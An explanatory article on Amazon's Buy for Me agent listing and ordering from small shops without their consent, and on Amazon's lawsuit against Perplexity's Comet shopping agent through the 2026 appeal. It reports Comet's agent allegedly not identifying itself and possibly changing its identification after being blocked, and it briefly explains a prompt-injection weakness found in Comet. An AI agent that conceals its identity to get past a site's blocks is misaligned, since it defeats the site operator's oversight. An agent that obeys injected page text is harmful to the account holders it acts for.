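Amazon was collecting product data from other stores' sites while keeping outside agents off its own. Some of those stores found out only through their orders. Around Christmas 2025, owners of small shops that had never sold on Amazon noticed orders from email addresses that were gibberish followed by "buyforme.amazon", and they began discussing them on social media. Bloomberg and Modern Retail reported the complaints on 6 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) and The Star's *Amazon AI tool blindsides merchants by offering products without their knowledge* (2026) are the same Bloomberg article under different headlines.

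Bloomberg interviewed six shop owners and Modern Retail interviewed five. At least two spoke to both, so the two articles include interviews with at most nine owners, though their accounts agree closely.

### Two stationery shops

Sarah Burzio runs Hitchcock Paper, a stationery shop in northern Virginia. The first strange orders did not worry her, because they brought in customers. Then some of those customers complained. One expected a stress ball the size of a softball, which the shop doesn't sell, but received the smaller one that Amazon's agent had ordered.

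Burzio could not have known from the order that anything was wrong. It was for a product she stocked, and she sent that product. The mistake was in Amazon's listing, but the customers, many of whom had been buying Christmas presents, wanted their refunds from her.

Burzio called Amazon's support numbers. One representative asked for her seller account number, which she had never had, and suggested that she open an account and pay $39 a month for seller support. Amazon had an email address for merchants who wanted to leave the programme, but they could use it only if they knew about it. The Star does not give the date Amazon took down Hitchcock Paper's products.

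In a post that Morton reproduced, Angie Chua said that Hitchcock Paper and a long-time customer had alerted her. Chua founded Bobo Design Studio, a stationery brand in Palm Springs, California, in 2016 and had always avoided selling on Amazon. In late December she, too, was getting orders from the strange addresses. The orders were often for a single item, which was unusual for her shop, and many were for products that were out of stock or discontinued. She cancelled several and refunded the customers.

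On 28 December Chua posted a video about it on Instagram, which soon had more than 500,000 views. She told the local television station KESQ (*Palm Springs small business alleges Amazon listed products for sale without consent*) that Amazon had listed her entire catalogue, including products she had long since deleted from her store. It isn't clear how an order for a deleted product could go through, since Amazon's agent has to use the store's own checkout.

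One listing, for a vinyl sticker, showed a pair of trousers, which Bobo has never sold. Chua accused Amazon of using AI images. Amazon said it did not generate AI images of a brand's products, and Chua herself described the picture to Modern Retail as a "totally random stock image". There is little evidence that it was AI-generated.

In her first post, Chua complained that merchants couldn't opt out. She then emailed Amazon's opt-out address, and Amazon removed her products. KESQ reported that Amazon removed the listings the same week she found them. Chua said Amazon's site still had what she called shell listings, with jumbled titles and descriptions made of search keywords from her original pages. She worried that these would draw people searching for her products away from her own website.

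Karla Hackman, a jewellery artist in Santa Fe, got her listings removed more easily. After seeing a warning in a social media group, she found a handful of her pieces on Amazon. She asked for their removal on a Saturday, and they were gone by Tuesday. Hackman, who works alone, told Bloomberg that she couldn't necessarily have handled 100 sudden orders.

Other merchants had trouble with the orders themselves. Shopify's software flagged some of Amazon's automated purchases as possible fraud. Emi Moon, who runs the digital art brand Peachie Kei, found that Amazon had listed even her gift cards. Morton quoted a merchant on Reddit whose customer was angry about not getting a free return label. The merchant couldn't email one without the customer's own email address.

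Chua set up a survey to find out how many others had the same experience. By midday on 6 January, 187 merchants had answered. They had heard about the problem and chose to respond, so the survey doesn't measure what share of the listed stores objected.

### When a supplier forbids sale on Amazon

Mochi Kids, the children's clothing company whose 4,000 products Amazon had listed, had a further problem because it also sells other companies' brands. Many independent brands supply shops under wholesale contracts that forbid resale on Amazon. These brands may worry about counterfeits, unauthorised resellers or their reputation. The e-commerce consultant Jessica Totillo Coster pointed out in Ecommerce Badassery's *368. Amazon Doubling Down on Shop Direct & Buy for Me Programs* that staying off Amazon can also make a brand more attractive to shops. A shop has more reason to stock a toy if its customers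 can't find the same toy on Amazon.

Suppose a brand supplies pyjamas to Mochi Kids under such a contract, and Amazon copies the Mochi Kids catalogue. If the brand then searched for its own name on Amazon and found the pyjamas listed as coming from Mochi Kids, it would reasonably suspect that Mochi Kids had broken the contract.

One of Mochi Kids's suppliers found its products on Amazon and contacted the company, which had to reassure the supplier that it hadn't put them there. "It builds distrust," said Amanda Stewart, Mochi Kids's founder.

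Stewart probably hadn't broken any contract, since she never agreed to the listings and the sales took place on her own website, though that would depend on the contract's wording. But a supplier that feels cheated can stop supplying the shop without suing. Because the listings come from the shops' websites and not the supplier's own, a supplier that sells through thirty shops may have to ask each of them to opt out.

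Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York who makes paper goods, sells wholesale to shops through a password-protected part of her website. The shops must submit certificates there so that she can exempt their orders from sales tax. Gorin used Buy for Me to buy a product that Amazon had taken from that wholesale section. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, they could pay the wholesale price without tax, and Gorin might owe the tax. Shoppers who saw her wholesale prices might also refuse to pay the retail price, either to her or to the shops she supplies.

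Amazon said it used public information, but neither side has explained how that fits Gorin's case. The password may have hidden the page from visitors while leaving the data behind it open to software.

### How Amazon made the listings

Retailers told The Information in January that they suspected Amazon of using bots or scrapers, programs that copy information from web pages. Amazon largely confirmed this in its answers to merchants, and it also said in The Independent's *Amazon tests listing sites that sell products it doesn’t* that product information came from the brand's site.

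Six months earlier, in July 2025, Business Insider had reported on internal Amazon documents about a larger plan, codenamed Starfish. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s secret Starfish project aims to become the world’s product source* (2025), the documents set the goal of making Amazon the best source of information on all products worldwide, whether or not Amazon sold them. AI models would combine data from external websites, images and other sources to write complete product information. Press reports on the documents said Amazon planned to crawl about 200,000 websites. Amazon also intended Starfish to make it easier for its own sellers to list their products.

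PPC Land's *Amazon opens Shop Direct to third party feeds* (2026) describes the merchants' complaints as a controversy over Starfish. Amazon's January statements mentioned only Shop Direct and Buy for Me, so Starfish's connection to the complaints is likely but unconfirmed.

Combining several sources would help explain the stranger errors, because the system has to decide which sources describe the same product. If it wrongly matches a small stress ball with another company's larger one, it may give the small ball the wrong size. A bad match could also put trousers on a sticker. If Amazon had only copied each page and been slow to check it again, its listings would have had old prices and sold-out products, but the sticker would have looked the same as on the merchant's page. Amazon has not said what caused either mistake.

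### Amazon's reply, and whether opting out is enough

Amazon gave several news outlets nearly the same statement. It said it was testing Shop Direct and Buy for Me and had received positive feedback. According to Amazon, the programs helped customers discover brands and helped businesses reach new customers and make more sales. Amazon also said businesses could opt out by email at any time and that it would remove them promptly.

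Amazon's spokesperson, Maxine Tagay, did not tell Bloomberg why the company had enrolled merchants without notifying them. When KESQ asked about consent, Amazon replied that it had "proactively introduced" several shops that it thought would benefit. That suggests Amazon had considered each shop, which is hard to believe because the listings included gift cards and deleted products. The analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Bloomberg that Amazon had "included a bunch of random e-commerce sites", and told Modern Retail that Amazon normally requires brands to apply, wait for an invitation or set up their own listings.

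There is a reasonable case for opt-out. Search engines have always listed public web pages without asking first, and most shops are glad of it. If Amazon had waited for each small shop to sign up, many owners would never have got round to it, including some who would have liked the sales. Coster described a merchant who received 38 of these orders between October and January, all with accurate product information, and had no trouble fulfilling them. The merchant was excited to reach people who might not otherwise have found the shop, and at first planned to stay in the programme. Burzio was also content until the complaints began.

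But merchants can opt out only if they know about the programme, and Amazon did not tell them. Stewart learned of it from Chua's video after unknowingly fulfilling some of the orders. A shop with listings but no orders might never find out, even if the listings had the wrong price or upset a supplier. Merchants who do find out then have to find the right email address. Coster reported in March that some merchants without Amazon seller accounts had been given "the runaround". Removal took about three days for Hackman, and Chua had to keep checking afterwards because of the fragments.

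The comparison with search engines also fits the plain link much better than Buy for Me, since only the link takes shoppers to the merchant's page before they pay. Amazon could have listed stores with a link and asked permission only before adding the Buy for Me button. That would have prevented most of the refunds.

Amazon could at least have notified the shops. It already knew each store's website, and online shops usually publish a contact address, so sending notices would have been far less work for Amazon than finding and checking the listings was for thousands of shops. Amazon removed listings fairly quickly for merchants who reached the right address, but that doesn't mean merchants who didn't know about the listings had consented to them.

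Some merchants might well have refused even accurate listings. Moon didn't want her brand associated with Amazon. Chua told KESQ that an occasional $3 or $11 sale was not worth it, and alleged that Amazon had copied successful products from Amazon Handmade, its marketplace for craftspeople. She offered no proof. Amazon had promised not to use Buy for Me transactions in sourcing decisions, but merchants have little way to check that.

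### The product feeds of 11 March 2026

On 11 March 2026 Amazon announced that merchants could supply their own data to Shop Direct through three feed syndicators, Feedonomics, Salsify and CedCommerce. A merchant gives a syndicator its catalogue once, and the syndicator sends it in the right format to every place where the merchant wants its products to appear. Amazon's Amanda Doerr told Retail Brew that a merchant already using one could ask it to "Turn it on for Amazon".

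The feeds synchronise the catalogue, prices and stock in real time. Suppose a shop sells its last blue mug at noon. The feed updates the stock to zero, and Amazon can withdraw the listing almost at once, rather than offering the mug until it next visits the shop's website. Amazon can respond just as quickly if the shop raises the price or stops selling the mug.

A feed should fix most of the errors caused by old data, which led to many of Chua's cancelled orders. It should also reduce errors like those with the trousers and the stress ball, because the merchant supplies the photograph and the size. But in its announcement, Amazon did not give up its right to modify titles and descriptions.

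A feed can also help a merchant comply with its wholesale contracts, if the merchant leaves out the products those contracts bar it from selling through Amazon. This works only if Amazon doesn't collect the listings for those products from the merchant's website anyway.

Feeds do not address the confusion over returns and card statements, which has little to do with product data. PPC Land noted that they also do not give merchants the customer's email address. Many shops use that address to win repeat business.

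A one-person shop may not pay for a syndicator, which could keep it from using the feeds. Amazon said a portal for merchants to send feeds directly was coming soon, and EMARKETER's *Amazon makes it easier for brands to drive sales without selling* gave the expected launch as later that month. In March, then, larger merchants had the easiest way to correct their listings, although most of the public complaints had come from very small ones.

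Amazon said large and small brands had asked to join. Doerr told Modern Retail that some of Amazon's existing sellers were also using Shop Direct for products they didn't sell in the marketplace. She said in Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) that the feeds were also meant to give Rufus better data. Kaziukėnas thought this was the main point. He said the feeds improved Amazon's data but that "the benefit to merchants is not clear".

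Taking part was still free, and Doerr declined to discuss any plans to make money from the programme. Coster warned that shops that came to rely on Amazon for customers would find it hard to leave if it later began charging. The merchant with 38 trouble-free orders had the same worry.

### Half a million products become tens of millions

Amazon also gave new figures on 11 March. Shop Direct had over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, an average of about 250 per merchant. Tens of millions of the products were eligible for Buy for Me.

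In early January Tagay had said the Buy for Me selection contained more than 500,000 items. Even if "tens of millions" meant only 20 million, the selection had grown about 40-fold in a little over two months. Tagay may have been repeating Amazon's figure from November, in which case the growth took nearly four months, but that was still far faster than in 2025. All US customers could now use Shop Direct in the app, on the website and in Rufus, whereas the programme had been a limited test the previous spring.

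Amazon said it had referred customers "millions of times" to products in other stores. That is a modest number for so many merchants, since even nine million referrals would average fewer than 23 per merchant over up to thirteen months. Many merchants had presumably joined only recently, and popular brands must have received far more than the average. Amazon could not say how many of the referrals led to a purchase.

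### Whether Amazon stopped listing stores without consent

PPC Land described the feeds as the start of a programme based on consent, because a merchant has to ask its syndicator to send the data. That is true of merchants who use a feed, but Amazon did not say that it would now list only those merchants or remove the stores it had added without asking.

Amazon's statements suggest that it would continue to use both methods. Its announcement told merchants where to find out about opting out. If Amazon listed only merchants who had signed up, they would need this only if they later changed their minds. Doerr told Modern Retail that feeds gave Amazon complete data directly from merchants, "rather than having to go source that ourselves" from public information online. This explains why Amazon would prefer a feed when it can get one, but she did not say what it would do about a shop that had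 no feed.

The size of the catalogue is stronger evidence. Amazon reported 100 million products on the same day that it opened the feeds, so few of those products can have come through the feeds. Amazon had probably collected most of the catalogue from public websites, although some merchants had asked to join earlier and others may have tried the feeds before the announcement. If Amazon had dropped every store that had not agreed, Shop Direct would have shrunk sharply, and Amazon announced no such reduction. Digital Commerce 360 expected the feeds to increase the number of merchants and products.

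After the feeds opened, Coster was still advising merchants on how to opt out. They could email Amazon, install an app that rejected orders from "buyforme.amazon" addresses, or set up their stores to cancel such orders automatically. Cancelling the orders lets merchants see what Amazon is listing, but some may still have to pay transaction fees on them.

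## November 2025 to late 2026: Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

On 4 November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up, to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had asked the agent to shop for them, but Amazon had told Perplexity that the agent was not welcome. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied the federal law against hacking to an AI agent before. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026, but it never took effect, and Amazon lost it on appeal in August. In September Amazon filed a new complaint that relied on contract law.

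### How Comet shops

Perplexity's browser, Comet, works much like Google Chrome. It runs on the user's own computer, and people can browse with it without using its AI features. Its distinguishing feature is an optional agent, which the appeals court called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained how it works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, his opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

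Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant for a desk lamp under $40. Comet requests a page of lamps, and Amazon's server sends the page to the user's computer, as it would if the user had searched by hand. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which choose the next step, perhaps opening the third lamp on the list, and send it back. Comet then requests that lamp's page from Amazon, and the Assistant takes another screenshot. The process repeats until the lamp is in the basket or has been ordered.

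The user's computer therefore exchanges data with Amazon and, separately, with Perplexity. On this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. But they receive pictures of what the logged-in user sees, which may include an address or past orders, and compute where to click. Perplexity based its defence on the lack of a direct connection, while Amazon based its case on Perplexity's control over what was clicked.

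### What Amazon alleged

Amazon first complained on 19 November 2024, about a year before the lawsuit, over Buy with Pro, a Perplexity feature that bought goods through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store unless the two companies reached terms, then broke the agreement.

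Perplexity released Comet in July 2025 to subscribers who paid $200 a month, and made it free to everyone on 2 October. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. On 31 October Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently" and must stop. Perplexity published a blog post about the demand on 4 November, the day Amazon sued.

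Much of the dispute was about whether AI agents identified themselves. Amazon's terms required them to do so. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing* reports that the terms also limited agents to the public parts of the site. Perplexity chose not to have Comet announce when the Assistant was active. Amazon called this a disguise and said it could not tell the Assistant from a human customer. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed how the Assistant identified itself after Amazon blocked it.

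Amazon gave safety as its reason for the rule. In a passage of the complaint quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, the company said it needed agents to identify themselves so that it could make sure they posed no risk to its customers. It also compared Perplexity to a burglar, arguing that trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick" was still unlawful, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

Perplexity called the demand bullying and said Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product because agents ignore advertising and upselling. Both companies may be right about the other's interests. A store has good reason to want to know when software is operating a customer's account, and Amazon does have advertising income to protect. In January 2026, Amazon told the court that its own shopping agent differed from Perplexity's and that the comparison was a distraction (Mealey's, 2026, *Amazon,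 Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots*).

Amazon could have sued for breach of its terms from the start. It relied instead on two computer-crime laws that also allow private lawsuits. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984 to deal with hacking. To win under the part of the CFAA that Amazon used, a company must show that the defendant:

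1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had,
3. obtained information by doing so,
4. obtained it from a "protected computer", a term that covers computers used in interstate commerce, including Amazon's servers, and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The other law is California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) of 1987. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed.

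Neither law requires a contract between the two sides, which helped Amazon because Perplexity could say that only its users had agreed to Amazon's terms. Earlier cases also favored Amazon. Kieran McCarthy, a critic of those cases, wrote in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026) that courts had almost always found a violation of the CFAA when a service used customers' logins after the website had sent it a letter telling it to stop.

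### The injunction of 9 March 2026

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the Assistant from using Amazon customers' accounts during the lawsuit. To get one, Amazon had to show that it would probably win the case, that it would probably suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, that the balance of hardship was in its favour, and that the order would serve the public interest.

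Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California at first indicated that the decision was close, but she granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) gives a detailed account of her reasons.

She relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it caused messages to go out through Facebook to its users' friends. Facebook told it to stop, but it carried on. The court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own.

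Chesney thought Amazon's position was the same. Its customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had refused access in writing. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was using the accounts without Amazon's authorisation and that private account information was reaching Perplexity's servers.

Amazon met the $5,000 requirement by counting the hours its employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Perplexity objected that the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* might limit "loss" to technological harm, such as damaged files. Amazon's staff costs would then not count, because Comet had not damaged anything. Chesney acknowledged the question but decided it for Amazon. McCarthy complained that she did not explain why, and thought requiring technological harm would be the easiest way to separate harmful intrusions from useful tools.

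The rest of Chesney's reasoning depended on her finding that Perplexity was probably breaking the law. She found that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm because Perplexity had made clear it would continue. Perplexity said it would lose its lead in AI shopping and the millions it had spent on Comet, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, courts largely discount losses that result from stopping illegal conduct. Comet could also still use the rest of the web. Perplexity argued that consumer choice and innovation served the public interest, but Chesney gave more weight to protecting computers from unauthorised access.

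The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the customer data it had collected there. Perplexity asked that Amazon post a $1 billion bond, based on Perplexity's market valuation, in case the injunction turned out to be wrong. Judge Chesney required no bond, because the order affected only a small part of Perplexity's business and she had too little information to value that part.

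McCarthy called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. The order did not discuss whether an agent was more like a browser or a human assistant who had borrowed the customer's password, or whether collecting data differed from carrying out a user's instructions. The criticism of the written order is fair. But Chesney had to follow *Power Ventures*, and McCarthy's deeper objection was to that decision, which had let websites block tools that their users wanted.

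Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. On 17 March, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit had put the order on hold during the appeal, so it never took effect.

### The appeal: who "accesses" Amazon's computers

In April Amazon told the Ninth Circuit that Comet was "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. At the hearing on 11 June, one of the three judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law written decades before AI shopping agents existed.

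On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Chesney had focused on authorisation, the second item in the list above. The appeals court did not rule on that because it decided that Amazon would probably fail on the first item. It reasoned that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, whether or not Amazon had allowed the access.

Smith took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court said the word refers to entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. For the technical facts, he quoted a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and several other organisations, including Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, explained that only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers therefore had not entered Amazon's system directly.

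That left the possibility that Perplexity had entered it through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Smith read the word as meaning a person, citing a dictionary and a legal definition that covers individuals, companies and other organisations. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

This alone does not clear Perplexity. As a company, Perplexity can be a "whoever", and it can break into a computer with a software tool. The court still had to decide who was using the tool, and it concluded that it was the user, not Perplexity. Perplexity might receive screenshots and send instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

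The opinion gives little argument for this last step, although the case depended on it. If "access" means making the connection, the customer clearly did that, because the connection came from the customer's computer. If it also includes deciding what that computer does once connected, Perplexity was much more involved.

Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at Amazon's checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon's system. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, while the Assistant acts on its own. Perplexity's comparison omits that the Assistant also compares products and picks one, and Amazon's reply omits that it does so only when a user asks.

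### What the court did with the earlier cases

*Power Ventures* was the main obstacle for Perplexity, since the Ninth Circuit had to either follow its own decision or explain why it did not apply. Smith wrote that the cases differed in several respects, though he explained only one. In 2016 the court had assumed that Power Ventures was accessing Facebook's computers and focused on whether the company had permission. Because the court had never decided what counts as access, the panel was free to do so.

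The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says that Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. That would be a good reason to treat Power Ventures and Perplexity differently, but the court wrote only that the earlier decision "implied" direct access.

Perplexity's best precedent was *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court decision. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to the extension's users and passed it to BrandTotal. The judge held that copying data from a user's computer did not count as accessing Meta's computers. Screenshots of Amazon pages are similar. But BrandTotal's extension only collected data while people used Facebook normally, and the Ninth Circuit accepted that the Assistant appeared to do more, so it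 did not treat *BrandTotal* as a perfect match either.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies to Amazon's civil case because the CFAA must mean the same thing in civil cases as in prosecutions. Smith wrote that even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, it was novel and far from the law's purpose of preventing hacking.

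Amazon's reading of the law could also have made its customers criminals. If Perplexity broke into Amazon's computers when it bought the lamp, then the person who asked for the lamp helped it do so, and prosecutors can charge people who help commit a crime. The court thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

The court's answer still leaves some risk, because if the customer is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon might try to sue the customer. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's articles, raised this possibility in comments on the ruling. Such a claim would be difficult under the CFAA because customers have Amazon's permission to use their own accounts. Amazon would have to show that sending an agent cancelled that permission.

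Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason, but the reasoning is less secure there. California defines access more broadly, and its law also covers a person who *causes* a computer to be accessed. Amazon could argue that Perplexity's servers do this each time they send an instruction. Smith acknowledged that the California definition might be broader, but held that the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the user. The user does cause the purchase by asking for it, but Perplexity may also have helped cause it.

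### The case for Amazon

Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity controls the browsing once the customer makes a request. If a customer asks for a lamp, Perplexity's servers process the page, compare the options and direct the browser to the next page. Perplexity itself said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

Suppose Perplexity employed people to look at screenshots from customers' computers and send back instructions about where to click. It would be natural to say that these employees were shopping on Amazon and that Perplexity was responsible for what they did there, even though every click went through a customer's computer. Perplexity uses a model on its own servers to do this work instead, and it is not obvious why that should make it less responsible.

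One reply is that the employees would be doing what the customer wanted and would see only what the customer was entitled to see. That is very different from hacking, and it is a reason to be careful with a law that can send people to prison. But this reply concerns whether the access should be a crime, and does not show that Perplexity had no access. Amazon can still argue that point, because the court declined to say whether a company with more control over its agent might gain access through that agent.

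Goldman also saw some merit in Amazon's position. Amazon had clearly said that it did not want agents in its store, and he asked why the law should not support that wish. He said website operators need a legal right to refuse visitors so that they can fend off attacks, but will claim more than they need if the law lets them. He did not think there was an easy answer.

Goldman recalled *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets before the public could. As he understood the facts, the brokers ran the software, and its maker kept helping by routing their requests through many network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against the maker on several legal theories. That result is hard to explain if only the person who runs the software is responsible. Goldman suggested that courts might reconcile the cases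 by examining how much help the maker gives, but warned that this would lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive trials.

On the other side, McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision as a better precedent than the one it replaced. Before the appeal, McCarthy had argued mainly that people should be able to delegate to software any task they may lawfully do themselves, because otherwise a website could use an anti-hacking law to block price-comparison tools and anything else that made its advertising less valuable.

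McCarthy thought that courts should protect "disclosed, user-directed software", but not malicious automation. Users direct Comet's Assistant, but Amazon's complaint was that Perplexity did not disclose it. A court using this test might well tell Perplexity to identify the Assistant, and Amazon could then block it. The test would help Perplexity only if the law also limited Amazon's freedom to refuse agents that identified themselves.

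The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which had filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, was concerned about journalism and research. Reporters sometimes study what a platform shows people by asking volunteers to install a tool that collects data from their accounts. The platform has not agreed to this, and under *Power Ventures* a letter from its lawyers might be enough to make the project a computer crime. This argument for reading the CFAA narrowly does not depend on one's view of shopping agents.

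The judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. EFF overstated the decision when it said the court had found Amazon's use of the CFAA "legally baseless". EFF also said it often had to discuss the law with developers who came to it for legal advice, including some who only made tools for other people.

### Weak evidence of harm

The Ninth Circuit also disagreed with Chesney about harm. Because Amazon had not shown that Perplexity was probably breaking the law, it needed evidence that the Assistant would do damage, and Smith found Amazon's evidence weak.

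Amazon's witnesses said the Assistant "may not select the best price", delivery method or product, which could damage customers' goodwill toward Amazon. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which customs officers had detained goods that an importer had promised to new customers. The importer's reputation would obviously suffer because those customers would not get what they had ordered. The court considered the harm from a somewhat worse experience on Amazon more abstract, especially when customers had chosen to use the Assistant.

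The security evidence was more serious but limited. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, had reported in October 2025 that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides text on a web page and the AI treats it as instructions. An agent logged in to a store could do real damage by following them. But only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Perplexity said that it had since dealt with the risks and that the expert had been unable to reproduce them fully.

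This was a judgment about the evidence in 2026, and it could change. If an attacker used Comet to place orders from Amazon accounts, Amazon would have a much better argument for an injunction.

The court did not mention lost advertising when it discussed harm, though many outsiders believe this worries Amazon most. Amazon might have chosen not to emphasise it because courts usually treat lost revenue as something a later payment can fix, so it rarely counts as irreparable harm. Emphasising it would also have supported Perplexity's claim that Amazon was protecting its advertising business.

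The court found no likely violation and little evidence of harm, so it concluded that an injunction would burden Perplexity for no good reason. It also concluded that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

### What the ruling leaves open

The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. They did not create new rules for AI agents or consider whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law, which covers wrongs like trespass. They also did not decide whether Amazon's staff costs count as a loss under the CFAA. Because the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, their finding about access was only a prediction about how the case would end.

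The prediction depends heavily on how Comet works. If another company's agent ran a browser on the company's own servers, the company would connect to Amazon directly and the CFAA might apply, even if the customer made the same request and the same kind of model ordered the same lamp. The law firm Ropes & Gray therefore advised AI companies to think about how they build their agents, and said that designs in which the user's device contacts the website carried less risk.

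The distinction between an agent on a shopper's laptop and one in a data centre is strange from Amazon's point of view, since the laptop agent is no safer for Amazon and is probably harder to detect. The distinction makes more sense if the CFAA only covers breaking in, because a customer who opens a page on a laptop is plainly not an intruder.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, overstated the result by describing it as leaving retailers with agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The court considered only two statutes and one product, and appeals courts in other parts of the country can reach a different view of the CFAA. The ruling also doesn't require stores to serve agents, and Amazon can still block Comet if it can recognise it.

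In footnote 5, the court added that its decision did not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". In this brief remark, the court did not say that Amazon's terms are enforceable against anyone in particular, but it suggested that Amazon could turn to them next.

### Amazon turns to contract law

Amazon first asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August decision. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026) reported the petition on 20 August. In it, Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September, which left the August decision in place.

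On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. The complaint relied on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon took the same approach when it blocked Meta's agent that weekend, telling shoppers that unauthorised agents violated its Conditions of Use.

Customers have clearly accepted those conditions, so Amazon has a fairly simple claim against a customer who uses a forbidden agent. But it has little reason to bring such claims. Each would be for a trivial sum against someone trying to buy from Amazon, and most would go to private arbitration under the terms it adopted in August. Amazon could close these customers' accounts instead, but would then lose their business.

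A claim against Perplexity would be worth more but harder to make. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity either agreed to the conditions itself or wrongly caused customers to break them. The history of Buy with Pro might help show agreement, because Perplexity managed its own Prime accounts at the time and somebody must have accepted Amazon's terms to open them. But that was in 2024, before Comet existed. To show that Perplexity wrongly caused customers to break the conditions, Amazon can cite its repeated warnings, which make it difficult for Perplexity to say it did not know about the terms.

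Perplexity could reply that such terms should not override a customer's decision to let an agent use the customer's own account. Cooley had listed this among the significant counter-arguments to the March injunction, along with doubts about whether the terms were enforceable. Amazon would also need to prove its losses from the breach, and the Ninth Circuit had been unpersuaded by its evidence of harm.

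One earlier case is encouraging for Amazon. The data company hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with it on the CFAA. LinkedIn then pursued its contract claim, and the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, according to Ropes & Gray. The case ended later that year with a judgment, accepted by both sides, under which hiQ owed $500,000 and came under a permanent injunction. LinkedIn's contract claim therefore got it most of what it had failed to get under the CFAA. Its case was easier than Amazon's, however, because hiQ had broken the agreement itself, while Perplexity can say that its users did the shopping.

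The amended complaint also accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit by telling the judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. How much this matters depends on which statement Amazon meant. Perplexity's most important claim to the court was that none of its computers had ever accessed Amazon's servers. If Amazon could disprove that, the August decision would lose its main factual basis, and Amazon could try its CFAA claim again on what the court had called "a different record". A false statement about something less central would damage Perplexity's credibility but leave the court's reasoning intact.

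Perplexity argued throughout the appeal that Amazon's data went first to the user's computer and reached Perplexity only in screenshots, and that the Assistant had no intentions apart from the user's. The judges accepted the first point without examining Perplexity's servers, because appeals courts normally work from the evidence the two sides have already submitted. The district court can order Perplexity to hand over records and can hear from its engineers.

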